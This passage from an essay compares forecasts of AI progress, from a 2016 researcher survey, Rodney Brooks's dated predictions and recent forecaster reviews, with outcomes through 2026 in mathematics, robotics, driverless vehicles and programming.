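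His verdicts were also partly subjective, as he acknowledges. He put the number of tasks reached at between 7 and 15, with 90 percent confidence. Accepting one more of the 10 percent tasks, such as the school essay, would have raised the score to 0.24. Accepting five more would have raised it to 0.34, which is worse than answering 50 percent every time. He could count only what laboratories had made public, which is a stricter test than feasibility because large companies have little reason to spend money on tasks such as winning at Angry Birds.

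Some of the press had led with these short-range dates. Lubin's *Experts Predict When A.I. Will Beat Humans In Everything* began with the predictions for Angry Birds after three years, poker after four, and laundry and StarCraft after six. By Levermore's count, only the poker prediction had come true by February 2023.

### Twelve of the forecasts in December 2026

Levermore judged that AI could already do eight of the 20 tasks due by mid-2026 in early 2023. More have followed, most strikingly in mathematics. The mathematics outcomes come from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The table gives the year by which the researchers thought AI had an even chance of being able to do each task or job. A question mark means the verdict is doubtful. Truck driving and retail sales are not among the 32 tasks because they come from the questions about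 whole occupations.

| Task in the survey | Even chance by | Outcome | Forecast gap in years | Source for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Write concise, efficient, human-readable Python code to implement simple algorithms" | 2024 | Reached by February 2023 | −1 or earlier | Levermore |
| A school history essay that "would receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors" | 2026 | Not by February 2023, very probably since (?) | −3 to 0 | Levermore, then inference |
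| Translate like a person "fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation" | 2024 | Not by February 2023, very probably since (?) | −1 to +2 | Levermore, then inference |
| "Perform as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition" | 2050 | Almost certainly reached by 2026 (?) | −24 or earlier | Inference from Todd |
| "Routinely and autonomously prove mathematical theorems that are publishable in top mathematics journals" | 2059 | Largely reached in 2026 (?) | About −33 | Todd |
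| A story "good enough to make it to the New York Times best-seller list" | 2049 | Not by February 2023, unclear since (?) | Not due | Levermore |
| "Play new levels of Angry Birds better than the best human players" | 2019 | Not by February 2023 | At least +4 | Levermore |
| "Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee" | 2022 | Not by February 2023, probably not since (?) | Probably at least +4 | Levermore, then inference |
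| "Physically assemble any LEGO set given the pieces and instructions" | 2024 | Not by February 2023, probably not since (?) | Probably at least +2 | Levermore, then inference |
| "Beat the fastest human runners in a 5 kilometer race", on two legs | 2028 | Not by February 2023 | Not due | Levermore |
| Truck driver | 2027 | Driverless on a few Texas routes, cost advantage unproven | Not due | Aurora's reports |
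| Retail salesperson | 2031 | Undecided | Not due | None |

Some of the doubt comes from the wording. An original essay by a language model will pass a "plagiarism detector" that looks for copied passages, but may fail one that guesses whether a machine wrote the text. A novel can be "good enough" for the best-seller list and never get there, because sales also depend on the publisher and the author's name. Robots that fold clothes existed by late 2025, but to qualify they must also match a shop worker's speed.

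The Putnam competition is a mathematics contest for university students. Language models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2025. Todd reports that by September 2026 the best score on FrontierMath, a collection of far harder problems with known answers, was 94 percent. Systems that good could very likely match the best Putnam students.

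The survey's question about research mathematics required a machine to come up with theorems as well as prove them. Todd reports that in September 2026 AI seemed to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize, although formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds more important open problems. People had posed those problems, so a strict reader could still say that AI had not met the survey's definition. But researchers in 2016 had expected the proofs to be the part that took until the middle of the century.

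Forecasts made years later were nearly as far off. A December 2024 survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a problem like those on the Millennium list, and their median answer was about 2054. That now looks 28 years too late, for an event that was less than two years away when they answered. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that its median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve such a problem by 2040. Todd himself had put the chance at 7 percent by the end of 2027. Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few who expected it, and Gary Marcus, who had objected to OpenAI's claims about the Rubik's Cube, called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

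Some critics of the 2017 headlines went further than predicting a late date. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *Yet another misguided prediction about AI* (2017), a reply to New Scientist's story about the survey, called it obvious that computers of the current kind would never be capable of "understanding mathematics", among other things. Its author could still argue that a machine can prove a theorem without understanding it, though most readers in 2017 would hardly have expected a machine to do one without the other.

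### Rodney Brooks's list

On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot-vacuum maker iRobot, published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel. He promised to review them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) found that they had held up well but that he had been "a little too optimistic" overall, even though many readers had thought him very pessimistic. In summer 2026, he scored the last of the predictions dated before 2030 in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, some of them early, leaving nineteen still to be scored.

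Most of his predictions say that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. Such a prediction fails only if the thing happens sooner, so it is correct even if the thing never happens. Because this format favours a sceptic, his overall success is less informative than the individual cases.

His best predictions were about robots. He predicted that no robot would give elderly people physical help with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028. By mid-2026 he knew of no reliable demonstration of even one of these tasks. He had also hoped that by about 2025 a laboratory would demonstrate a robot that could carry a parcel from a van into a house, but he had seen nothing close to it. Progress on robot hands with fingers had been "very slow", which is the main reason to doubt that a robot can now assemble any Lego set. He expects the dexterity of robots in use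 to "remain pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036.

Brooks was too pessimistic about driverless taxis, at least on a plain reading. He wrote that no major American city would have a service that let passengers choose where to be picked up and dropped off before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo already runs one in several cities. Brooks puts such cases in a category he calls "hemming and hawing", and argues that Waymo hasn't delivered what companies promised because its staff sometimes tell the cars what to do. That is a fair complaint about the promises, but a passenger in a taxi with no driver would probably say that the predicted service arrived at least six years early.

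His prediction that such services would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028 looks much safer. In the summer he expected Waymo to be in ten cities by the end of 2026. It reached 13 or 14 in September, still far short of 50.

Brooks also predicted that the "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, based on already published work. He counts large language models as a hit, since they became famous in 2023 and the transformer paper had appeared in 2017. The timing was impressive, though he admits he had no idea what the thing would be. But language models are themselves neural networks with many layers, so they are a success for deep learning rather than something beyond it. He also expected newspapers to be writing by 2020 that the era of deep learning was over.

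### Recent forecasters expected too little

Todd's review covers the 18 months up to October 2026. He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Only the heads of AI companies were generally too optimistic, though not by much. When they said that something would happen in six months, it typically took six to 18 months.

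In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath at the end of 2026, higher than most people's guesses. AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23 percent for the end of 2026, and models reached 53 percent a year early. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed that figure by July.

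Another group of forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared their forecasts with the results at the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, 40 percent, was almost exactly right. It helped that they were looking only a year ahead and that OpenAI's o3 model had just raised the best score from 2 to 24 percent. Their forecasts were still too low for computer-use tasks (60 percent against an actual 72.6 percent) and for a test of hacking, where they were 20 points too low.

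Most of the evidence in both reviews concerns software tests and sales, where progress has been fastest, so it doesn't show that forecasters also expect too little from robots. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

### The same direction, or not?

Nearly everybody expected too much progress in robots' physical dexterity. The researchers expected it too soon for laundry and probably for Lego, and the newspapers expected robots in ordinary kitchens too soon. Even Brooks, who had set out to correct the hype, was disappointed by the lack of demonstrations.

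In mathematics, by contrast, the researchers' forecast was decades too late, since they expected machines to need until about 2059 to prove publishable theorems. Marcus dismissed as fantasy a result that seems to have been achieved about a year later. Press coverage in 2017 offered hardly any opinion of its own. Digital Journal's list of dates, for example, runs from translation to surgery, like the paper's abstract, and omits mathematics. Readers had to look inside the paper to find the mathematics forecast.

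Companies and newspapers promised driverless cars far too early, while Brooks predicted a driverless taxi service later than one arrived. The surveyed researchers gave machines an even chance of driving trucks by 2027. That estimate may turn out to be close if a few working routes are enough, but it will be too early if the machines must also be cheaper than human drivers, as the survey's definition requires.

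Whether predictions about software were too early or too late depends on the task. Machines could write simple programs slightly sooner than researchers expected, but the DeepCoder headlines were several years early about software for people who can't program. The leading AI companies reached the share of machine-written code that Oak Ridge forecast for 2040 far ahead of that date.
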